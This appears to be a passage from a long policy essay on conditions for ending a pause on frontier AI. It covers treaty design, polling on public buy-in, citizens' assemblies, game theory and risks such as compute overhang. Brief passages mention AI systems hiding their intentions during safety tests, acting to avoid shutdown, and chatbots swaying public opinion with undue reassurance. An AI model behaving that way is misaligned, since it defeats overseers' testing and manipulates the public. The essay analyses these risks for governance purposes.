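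Waiting moves the dispute to the fifth year, when the agreement ends unless the parties settle it. A government that wanted to resume the race could then end the agreement by continuing to refuse a settlement. Finke assumes that 33 governments have signed, China and all the NATO members, and he suggests letting a smaller group decide if unanimity looks unlikely. Developers who expected the talks to fail could also prepare during the last year and start very large training runs the day the treaty lapsed.

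The withdrawal clause weakens the agreement further. Finke set the notice period at four months because the fastest recent frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty was catching up. That is shorter than the notice period in most comparable agreements. No member could count on more than four months of restraint from the others, since a country that wanted to leave would judge for itself whether events were extraordinary. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But that treaty, which limited warships, let any member end it, on two years' notice, once a minimum term was over. Japan gave notice in December 1934, early enough to end the treaty as soon as that term was over.

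The public has no formal part in the plan. None of the four criteria concerns public consent, and governments would negotiate over a draft written by officials and experts. Some national legislatures would have to ratify the treaty, but before the conditions for ending the halt existed. Britain handled mitochondrial donation better, because Parliament set the terms for an exception in 2008 and voted again in 2015 before any clinic could use the technique.

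Legislatures could vote on the AI conditions too, perhaps after citizens' assemblies had examined the draft. Under Finke's default, however, a deadlock would remove the limits altogether, so people who rejected the conditions as too weak could help to bring that about. To prevent this, the limits would have to stay in place while the organisation tried again, but then the halt might never end.

### Who gains from a deadlock?

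| Proposal | What it would halt | What ends the halt | Who decides | The public's part | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4's level | At least six months, with safety rules written | Laboratories, or governments if they refused to pause | None | Unclear |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Its support is required | The ban stays |
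| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Working alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project | The United States and China at first | None in these conditions | The limit presumably stays |
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days | Legislators, who set the wait | Through elections | The wait ends anyway |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Passing each capability limit | Sufficient safeguards | Unsettled, but each company in Pachocki's version | None | The limit stays for companies that keep their promise |
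| Finke | Training above a computation limit | Conditions that a new organisation drafts | Member governments | None | The treaty ends after five years, or seven if extended |

The outcome of a deadlock may matter more than the wording of the conditions, because whoever prefers that outcome has little reason to negotiate. Opponents of superintelligence could wait under the Statement or the draft by Scher and colleagues, and developers could wait under Finke's. A default that both sides disliked would give them more reason to settle. For example, if the parties failed to agree, the limit on computation might rise by a small, fixed amount each year. Developers would find that too slow, and people who expect a catastrophe would object, with some justification, that it loosened the limits without evidence of safety.

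## Could strong public buy-in for frontier AI be measured?

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in", so someone would have to assess public support before the ban could be lifted. Opinion polls, referendums, votes in parliament and citizens' assemblies could each do this, but they might give different results. Polls from 2026 show that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI. They provide much less evidence about what would persuade those people to end a halt, which the Statement's condition depends on.

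### Four polls in three weeks

Polls are cheap and quick, and pollsters can repeat them every month. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls from 2026. Four took place between mid-September and early October, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems and Amodei had called for a slower pace.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
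|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% slow down (43%) or stop (12%) |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
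| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% slow down (47%) or stop (30%) |

In the fifth poll, which Fox News ran in January, 59% of 1,005 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance does not explain a 22-point gap. Wording probably explains much of it, because Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to stop or slow down and no reason to carry on, while the CBS question gave no reasons at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, yet nearly a third chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll a week later.

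Republicans' views also seem to change with the question. In the CBS poll, 41% of them wanted companies to slow down or stop. But 54% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 59% told YouGov much the same in October. A campaigner on either side could cite a poll to show that most Republicans agree with them.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, gives the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. It asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. The ban won 63% to 17% when the only alternative was no regulation, but lost 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The standards option also included appealing details, such as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons.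 A pollster could therefore make the public appear to support or oppose a ban by choosing which alternative to offer.

Some preferences hold up when the question is worded differently. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that made voters choose between careful development and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Americans clearly want some restraint on AI companies. But Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, is right that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals, so these results are only a rough guide to whether the public would support lifting a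 ban.

### Polls about starting a halt don't show how to end one

When people tell a pollster they support a halt, their answer doesn't show whether they want it to last until evaluators have tested the systems, until Congress has passed a law, until scientists agree the systems are safe, or forever.

Pollsters often specify when a pause would end, but they don't test that condition separately. Quinnipiac's condition, "until their safety can be evaluated", would be met as soon as a good test existed, even if a model then failed it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, found that 67% favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". A law could meet that condition without making any system safer. The AI Policy Institute's ban would end only when research proved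 the systems safe, which might never happen. Large numbers of people accepted each of these pauses, but none of the questions shows whether they noticed how it would end.

No pollster appears to have asked people directly whether they would accept the end of a halt once a named condition was met. The closest poll is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted and the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "superhuman AI" to them, asked about its benefits and risks, and then asked how companies should develop it.

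The firm counted people as "not bought in" if they opposed ever developing superhuman AI, or opposed developing it before confirming that people could control it and make it safe. It counted them as "bought in" if they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. By this measure 64% were not bought in, 16% were, and another 16% were ambiguous.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) compares the 64% with the 5% who support fast, unregulated development. This makes opinion look more lopsided than it was. About another 11% would have let companies proceed in the ordinary way, so the fairer comparison is 64% against 16%.

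The firm's definition of buy-in also concerns development under current conditions, whereas the Statement's ban would end only after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. But the figures allow a rough guess at buy-in at that point. The 64% consists of 30 percentage points who said never and 34 who were waiting for proof. If the proof arrived and everyone kept to their answer, those 34 would join the 16 already bought in, for a total of 50%. If the ambiguous group agreed as well, the total would be 66%. The Statement does not specify whether either figure would count as "strong".

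Even this estimate assumes that people would believe the proof. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Bryson Gillette found that one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

A better poll would not be hard to run and would cost about as much as an ordinary survey. A pollster could tell one random group that independent evaluators had tested a system for a year and published the results, another that Congress had passed a licensing law, and a third that China had accepted the same limits, then ask people in each group whether they would end the halt. Differences between the groups' answers would show which conditions change people's minds.

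### How firm are these opinions?

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Half of the same voters thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, whose bid for Congress the AI industry had campaigned against, so the sponsor had no reason to want AI to come last.

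Other surveys also found that voters gave AI low priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

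People who rarely think about a subject may make up an answer when polled. Rethink Priorities, a research group that polled 2,444 Americans about an AI pause in April 2023, warned that such surveys can collect these pseudo-opinions. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that when Pew offers "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI, sometimes as many as a fifth of people choose it. Without that option, many of them would presumably pick another answer.

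General worry about AI has been much steadier. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. So the public's unease looks real and durable, but a campaign could still change its views on particular policies.

Pollsters can reduce the problem by explaining the subject first. A questionnaire in Program for Public Consultation (2025) begins with a short account of what AI programs can do and how they differ from older software. But whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the result, and even measuring who is well informed is difficult. Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a quiz on what AI can already do, and 72% of the high scorers were not bought into superhuman AI, against 49% of the low scorers. Respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can deceive people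 and act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly measured whether they had heard about the dangers, and the gap may not mean that knowledge in general makes people more cautious. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI were more supportive than average.

### Referendums and votes in parliament

A referendum would give a much clearer "yes", because a majority of voters would have accepted a specific text with a date and legal effect. But it would leave out children, foreign residents and anyone who doesn't vote, and the Swiss votes showed that many people who do vote misunderstand what they are voting on.

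The practical obstacle is that the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, don't hold national referendums. The US Constitution does not provide for them, and China has never held one. American states do hold referendums, but a vote in California would not bind Texas.

Campaign spending would also matter. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and they won with about 59% of the vote. Frontier AI companies could afford much more, and their products can write persuasive messages. Opponents of AI would have unpaid volunteers and a suspicious public on their side, so the companies wouldn't be certain to win, but the result might reflect resources as much as opinion.

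A vote in parliament costs almost nothing extra, can happen within weeks, and has authority that no poll or assembly has. A "yes" would mean that a majority of elected members accepted the end of the halt and were willing to answer for it at the next election. But they would risk little if few people vote on the basis of AI. It's also hard to see a general election as a mandate on AI. Labow reports that AP-NORC found 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while the Democrats and Republicans were each preferred by fewer than a quarter.

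Companies can influence legislators more cheaply than they can a whole electorate, because legislators are fewer and need campaign funds. A free vote, like Britain's on mitochondrial donation, at least stops party leaders from deciding the result. So a parliamentary vote is an excellent way to authorise the end of a halt, but on its own it is fairly weak evidence of public buy-in.

### What assemblies on AI have done

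The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw lots among those who accept so that the members match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. The OECD had counted almost 600 such bodies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes them.

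Unlike a poll, a "yes" from an assembly indicates what a cross-section of the public thinks after studying the question, which may differ from what the rest of the public thinks now. Most people who are invited decline, so members are unusually willing to give up their weekends. Assemblies also cost far more than polls. France's climate convention of 2019–20, which had 150 members, cost more than €5 million. Even a perfectly random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so a 55–45 split would not show that most of an equally well-informed public would agree.

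Organisers could steer an assembly by choosing its question, briefing and experts. A company or government that wanted a "yes" would do better to control these choices than to interfere with the lottery that selects the assembly's members.

Several bodies of this kind have already discussed AI:

- In 2019 two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether AI systems should be able to explain their decisions if this made them less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in medicine, such as diagnosing strokes, but gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.
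- In 2023 Meta commissioned Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run a forum on chatbots for about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants ended slightly more favourable to AI than they began.
- In early 2024 sixty Belgians met over three weekends to advise on Europe's approach to AI.
- Later that spring Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who responded discussed online scams and deepfake advertisements in small video meetings. Taiwan's parliament passed a law that summer requiring large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

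These experiences show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and sometimes influence a law. They are poor evidence of what an assembly would decide about a halt, since none of these bodies had to consider whether to stop or resume frontier development. They also don't show which way opinion would move. Meta's participants became more favourable towards AI, while the people recruited for *GM Nation?* became more opposed to GM crops. Meta's forum was hardly a neutral test, since a technology company paid for it and it was about a product people already use.

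Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, argues that the usual alternative is worse, because small groups inside companies now privately make rules that affect millions of people. She is associate director of the Stanford lab, so she has a professional interest in the method, but her description of how companies write most of their rules is fair.

### A world assembly and the stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They had already argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). The new essay gives the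 assembly the more specific job of helping rivals trust one another enough to slow down.

Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the AI race being closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, as they think it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only an outside authority can make them stop. In a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, and they chase hares only when they stop trusting the rest.

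Suppose, for example, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 75%. Reassurance can therefore change its decision. But if racing were worth 5 when the rival slowed down, and still 3 when it didn't, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and reassurance wouldn't change the decision.

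Trust is harder to achieve with more developers. If five must all hold back and they decide independently, each must believe that every other developer is about 93% likely to hold back to have the same 75% confidence that all four will.

According to the essay, reassurance needs both a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do some of the verifying. But the companies choose these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company or government has little reason to trust the evaluators' findings. An assembly that belonged to neither side could be a more credible witness.

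The AI race may not be a stag hunt, in which each side would slow down if it expected the other to do the same. The Treasury official who said that America can't pause because China won't was describing a stag hunt. But President Trump seemed to be describing a different game when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", a remark that Hendrix quotes. If leaders believe that winning alone is worth more than slowing down together, an assembly would have to change what they want as well as what they expect from each other.

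An assembly chosen by lot could represent humanity, but it could not detect a secret training run. That would still require inspectors, though the members could judge whether the inspectors had been honest and thorough. The Chinese government also might not trust an assembly funded by American foundations, or might not let the Chinese members speak freely.

It is possible to organise a world assembly. The Global Assembly on climate brought together 100 people in 2021. Its organisers drew places at random from a population map, and local organisations recruited someone in each. The members deliberated online with interpreters, but the assembly had little visible effect on that year's climate talks. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international negotiations on AI. In September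 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for those assemblies.

Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes Landemore's cheaper suggestion of using the companies' own chatbots to ask people what they think about AI. OpenAI and Google each reach around a billion people a month, so this would produce an enormous number of answers but, as with *GM Nation?*, not a representative sample. It would miss non-users, and 27% of those not bought into superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette poll had never used AI tools. The companies would also be running the interviews about whether their own work should continue, the same conflict of interest that Target Malaria had in Burkina Faso's villages.

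### Would everyone else accept the verdict?

An assembly's approval is a useful sign of public buy-in only if people who weren't in it respect the decision. In the best-known success, 64% of the members of Ireland's citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and a year later 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

Other proposals that came out of citizens' assemblies have failed at referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new electoral system by 146 votes to 7. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in the 2005 referendum, short of the 60% it needed, and support fell to 39% when the province voted again four years later. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's work, with 68% voting against one and 74% against the other.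 The government had changed some of the assembly's wording, which may have reduced support. Still, these results are a reason not to treat an assembly's verdict as a forecast of what the whole public would decide.

Survey experiments help explain why. Goldberg and Bächtiger asked Germans to compare hypothetical citizens' forums and found that they had reservations about giving the forums binding power. They were also more willing to accept a forum whose recommendations they already liked. In Belgium, Van Dijk and Lefevere found that holding an assembly can reduce support for politicians who then ignore its advice. An assembly can therefore lend legitimacy to a decision, but it probably can't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is immoral that building it is acceptable.

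The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and argues that researchers should concentrate on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after a few months, but parties, unions, churches and campaign groups will still be there when something goes wrong. The Swiss farmers' union, for instance, had much more influence on how long the GM moratorium lasted than a randomly selected panel could have had.

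Assemblies may be better suited to narrower jobs than giving a final yes or no. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests several, such as setting limits in advance so that officials could act quickly in an emergency and citizens would know how far officials could go. An assembly could also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For a pause, one assembly would help write the exit condition at the start, and a later one would check whether officials had followed it. Parliament would still make the final decision, and voters who disliked it would have a published standard to judge it by.

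### Whose buy-in counts?

Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, but a catastrophe could affect everyone. Even a perfect measurement of American opinion would leave out more than 95% of the people at risk.

Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In Britain, 62% of people say that products and services using AI make them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, according to Ipsos's *The British reserve*. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that Americans were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their economy worse. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents to Ipsos's survey thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared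 with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample leaned towards educated city dwellers, who may also be careful about criticising something their government promotes. People who like AI products may still oppose superintelligence, which these surveys did not ask about.

With that caution, the differences suggest that developers could win a worldwide vote more easily than an American one. In a world assembly of 1,000 members chosen in proportion to population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American. A global majority might lift a ban that most Americans wanted to keep. Requiring a majority in every country would avoid this, but it would give each country a veto, with the same results as a local veto over wind turbines.

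One reply is that governments already represent people everywhere and could agree on the terms of a treaty. This works tolerably for India or Brazil, if they take part in the negotiations, but not for people who can't remove their government. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, most governments would also have no vote at first. A more modest reply is that consent from some of the people affected is better than consent from none. American voters can't speak for Kenyans, but an American legislature that refused to lift a halt would protect Kenyans from American systems.

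A workable compromise might require approval from the legislature of each country with frontier developers, after a world assembly has given a public advisory opinion. The assembly could not stop anyone, but it could embarrass two governments that went ahead after most of a fair sample of humanity had advised against it. IUCN's resolutions have roughly the same force. Approval from China's legislature would be the weaker check, because the National People's Congress does not vote against the leadership.

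### Can the public judge whether AI is safe?

Experts disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence, and the evidence includes technical tests that few people can follow. Critics of requiring public buy-in therefore worry that it would have the public decide a scientific question it can't answer.

The usual reply is that nobody is asking the public to judge safety, since the Statement has a separate condition for scientific consensus. The public seems happy with this division of labour. In a Gallup survey, 72% of Americans thought independent experts should run safety tests. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll ranked international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies.

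The public still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should get the benefit. These questions are not technical, so safety engineers have no special authority over them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers. A proof that superintelligence would obey its owners would not address concerns about misuse or workers, and might make those about misuse worse. As with GM crops, the public could reasonably withhold its consent if it hears only about safety.

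This division of labour works well when experts agree. If half of them put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand and the other half at one in ten, people can't decide whether the risk is acceptable without first deciding which experts to believe. The residents' panel in Cambridge faced a milder version of this problem, but it had the NIH guidelines to work from, and frontier AI has nothing comparable yet.

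Lay people have some ways to judge between experts, such as asking who pays them, whether their earlier predictions came true, what evidence would change their minds, and whether the other side's best witness has an answer. Juries do this in trials over medicines and aircraft, with mixed but tolerable results. An assembly could do it for AI given enough time and money, but a poll respondent with thirty seconds could not, and neither could most voters in a referendum unless someone they trusted had questioned the experts first.

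## Would a public-buy-in condition hold, or make a pause permanent?

Even if public buy-in were measured fairly, a pause that depended on it could fail in two opposite ways. Critics fear it would never end, because much of the public would stay afraid whatever the evidence showed. Many supporters fear it would end too soon, because a rival country or a new government would break it. Both could happen to the same pause, since it might last decades in a country that asks its citizens and a few years in one that doesn't. The outcome depends partly on politics and partly on little-noticed details of the exit clause, such as whether a test can lapse after someone has met it.

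### Why a pause might never end

Governments often extend temporary halts. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months while it reviewed their safety. Those reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last ones in April 2023.

Lifting an AI pause would be politically difficult for similar reasons. The people who won the pause would still be organised when it came up for review, and would only have to defend the status quo. A politician who lifted it would take the blame for any disaster, but would get little credit for benefits that people had never experienced. Evidence of safety might not help much either. One of the main worries about advanced AI is that a system could hide its intentions during testing, so good test results would not reassure everyone.

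Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, raised a related objection when the Statement on Superintelligence came out. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Waiting "until proven safe" concerned him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But the Statement calls for broad scientific consensus, and scientists may disagree about what level is acceptable. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's two criteria. British mitochondrial donation may have come closest, but the law governing it required neither.

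Another objection is financial. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a November essay on the online AI-risk forum LessWrong, argues that only cheaper computing power and investment drive AI progress. Computing power gets cheaper slowly, while investment has grown much faster but depends on investor confidence. According to the essay, a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest dry up, after which restarting would be hard. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

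Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wants the public to know more about the dangers, had rejected the first part of this argument three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, although some of her colleagues seem afraid to do it.

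Grace is probably right that people would remember, but wolajacy argues that the money would go elsewhere. The record gives this some support, since no company built a reactor in Switzerland after the nuclear halt expired. But reactors were expensive and earned nothing until they were finished. Under most proposals for an AI pause, companies could continue selling their existing models, which would keep many of their engineers, chips and customers in place. Developers would therefore probably restart soon after the law let them, though it is much less certain that the law would let them.

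### What a longer wait costs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint but warns against setting the standard for ending it too high. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he points out that during a pause people keep dying of other causes and civilisation stays exposed to other catastrophes.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. He assumes, generously, that safe superintelligence would remove both risks. Another year of waiting is then worth it if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people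 alive today. Carlsmith thinks research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

This reasoning can conflict with a requirement for scientific consensus. Suppose several years of research have cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, and another year would cut it only to 1.95%. On Carlsmith's figures the pause should end, but many scientists would refuse to call a 2% chance of killing everyone safe. The public might also refuse to consent, even if it understood the calculation, because comparing numbers of deaths doesn't settle who may expose other people to a risk.

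A delay would still harm some people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. One reply, on the website for the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, is that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure (*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*). Pollsters could ask them, and the answers would be relevant to any test of public buy-in, because seriously ill people would lose the most from a long wait.

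### Why a pause might end too soon

Competition is the most obvious threat to a pause. Like Landemore and Tang, Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and he includes the risk of extinction in the payoffs. In his example of two rival countries, that risk is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing while the other country waits would therefore raise the risk by 40 percentage points, but a rumour of cheating could still lead both to start racing.

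The United States could not keep up a pause alone for long. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, compares models' scores on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. A Chinese model released on 23 October scored 162, and an American model had first exceeded that score on 23 April. By this rough measure, the American lead is six months. Abu Baker concludes that American companies could safely slow down for a month or so without China's agreement. That seems right, but a month would be too short for most of the safety work that people want a pause for.

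Secret work on algorithms, which inspectors can't detect by counting chips, is a slower threat. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued while the leading developer stood still, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, as Carlsmith says, although AI that does research could speed it up again.

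He concludes that limits on computing power might hold for a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, but that a pause lasting decades would be very difficult. The surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was working on algorithms would be frightening. People who want to wait until the public agrees may therefore not have enough time.

The scientific test is harder to apply internationally, because it may require governments to share what they most want to hide. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and keep them from its competitors. But an international panel certifying an American system as safe might include experts from China, and the American government would assume that anything they saw would reach Beijing. Leaked methods would then help any secret projects and shorten the pause. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checks or more neutral evaluators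 might help, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

A pause also has to survive elections, because a new leader can withdraw from a treaty or repeal a law. Britain's government dropped its party's promise on fracking within weeks of a change of prime minister. Requiring a test of public support before the pause is lifted offers some protection, because a leader who skipped the test would visibly be breaking a rule. But it protects the pause only where the government measures opinion honestly. If a democracy waited for its voters and an authoritarian rival did not, the condition would hold back only the democracy. This trade-off is real, and Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit it.

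Supporters of a pause reply that a government can start one without promising to continue it alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

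Companies could make a similar offer. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause by one company that would end if its competitors did not follow, with staff moving to safety research and products in the meantime. This limits what the company can lose. But Irving, a safety researcher, admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others will follow, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

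A public-buy-in condition fits poorly with either plan. A country that must be able to resume quickly when talks fail can't also promise to wait for its citizens' approval, unless the rule includes an exception for that case. The exception would need a narrow trigger and a separate vote, because almost any government could claim that a rival was about to cheat.

### Would AI jump ahead when a pause ended?

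During a pause on training, engineers could keep making better chips. When the pause ended, developers could use all of those chips at once, and AI might improve faster than it would have without a pause. Safety researchers would have little time to study each new level of ability. Critics call this stored-up capacity an overhang, and Carlsmith lists it among the ways restraint could backfire.

If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same budget will buy four times as much after a five-year pause. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, each unit of computation would achieve about 180 times as much as before. Together, these gains would let the same budget achieve roughly 700 times as much as soon as the pause ended.

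Jumps like this seem to be rare in the history of technology. The land speed record is one of the better examples. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 drivers began to set records in jet-powered cars, and within little more than two years the record rose from about 400 miles per hour to 600. But aviation was a huge market for jet engines, so their makers didn't need racing drivers as customers. AI developers, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve their products.

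That reply is weaker if companies keep buying chips to run their existing models for more customers, as they probably would. If the AI winter that wolajacy predicts came, a jump would be less likely, because investors who had abandoned AI would not be paying for chips. A jump seems more likely after a pause of a few years, and a loss of momentum after a much longer one. Governments could prevent most of the jump by raising the limits in steps instead of removing them all at once.

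### Who could capture the tests?

Developers would have an interest in winning public approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers people there saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people), because otherwise the public would be angry and stop them. Persuading voters is a normal part of politics, and opponents of AI would be campaigning too, but the process is captured if one side also chooses the question, the pollster or the date.

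The scientific test could be abused in the same way. Opponents could insist that researchers paid by AI companies don't count, which would exclude many of the people who know the systems best. Companies, which decide who gets access to their systems, could insist that only researchers with access count. The best protection is to choose the panel's rules, the wording of the public question and the threshold before the pause begins, when neither side knows which choices will favour it. Any later change would then be easy to see, though this would not remove bias.

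Protecting the public from the technology itself is harder. Jeffrey Ladish, another signer, describes superintelligence as able to out-think people in persuasion and politics as well as in science. But the problem could arise without superintelligence, because chatbots already answer questions about AI for an enormous number of people. Suppose 58% of the public supports lifting a pause, and the threshold is 60%. A chatbot that changed the minds of one in twenty opponents would push support past the threshold, and it might do so just by sounding a little more reassuring than the evidence justified.

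There are partial remedies. A pause on training would at least stop chatbots from becoming more persuasive through larger training runs. Auditors could ask each company's models the same questions about the pause every month and publish the answers. A jury-like assembly could hear evidence from human witnesses and keep phones out of the room. These measures would do little to protect a national poll or referendum, because people will have been talking to these systems for years before anyone asks their opinion. An assembly would be easier to protect, though it is small.

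### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, each year there is a 30% chance that scientists agree superintelligence would be safe and, independently, a 40% chance that the public strongly supports building it. If the pause ends only in a year that meets both conditions, it has a 12% chance of ending in any given year (0.3 × 0.4). The mean wait is then about 8 years (1/0.12), and there is a 28% chance that the pause is still in place after ten years (0.88¹⁰).

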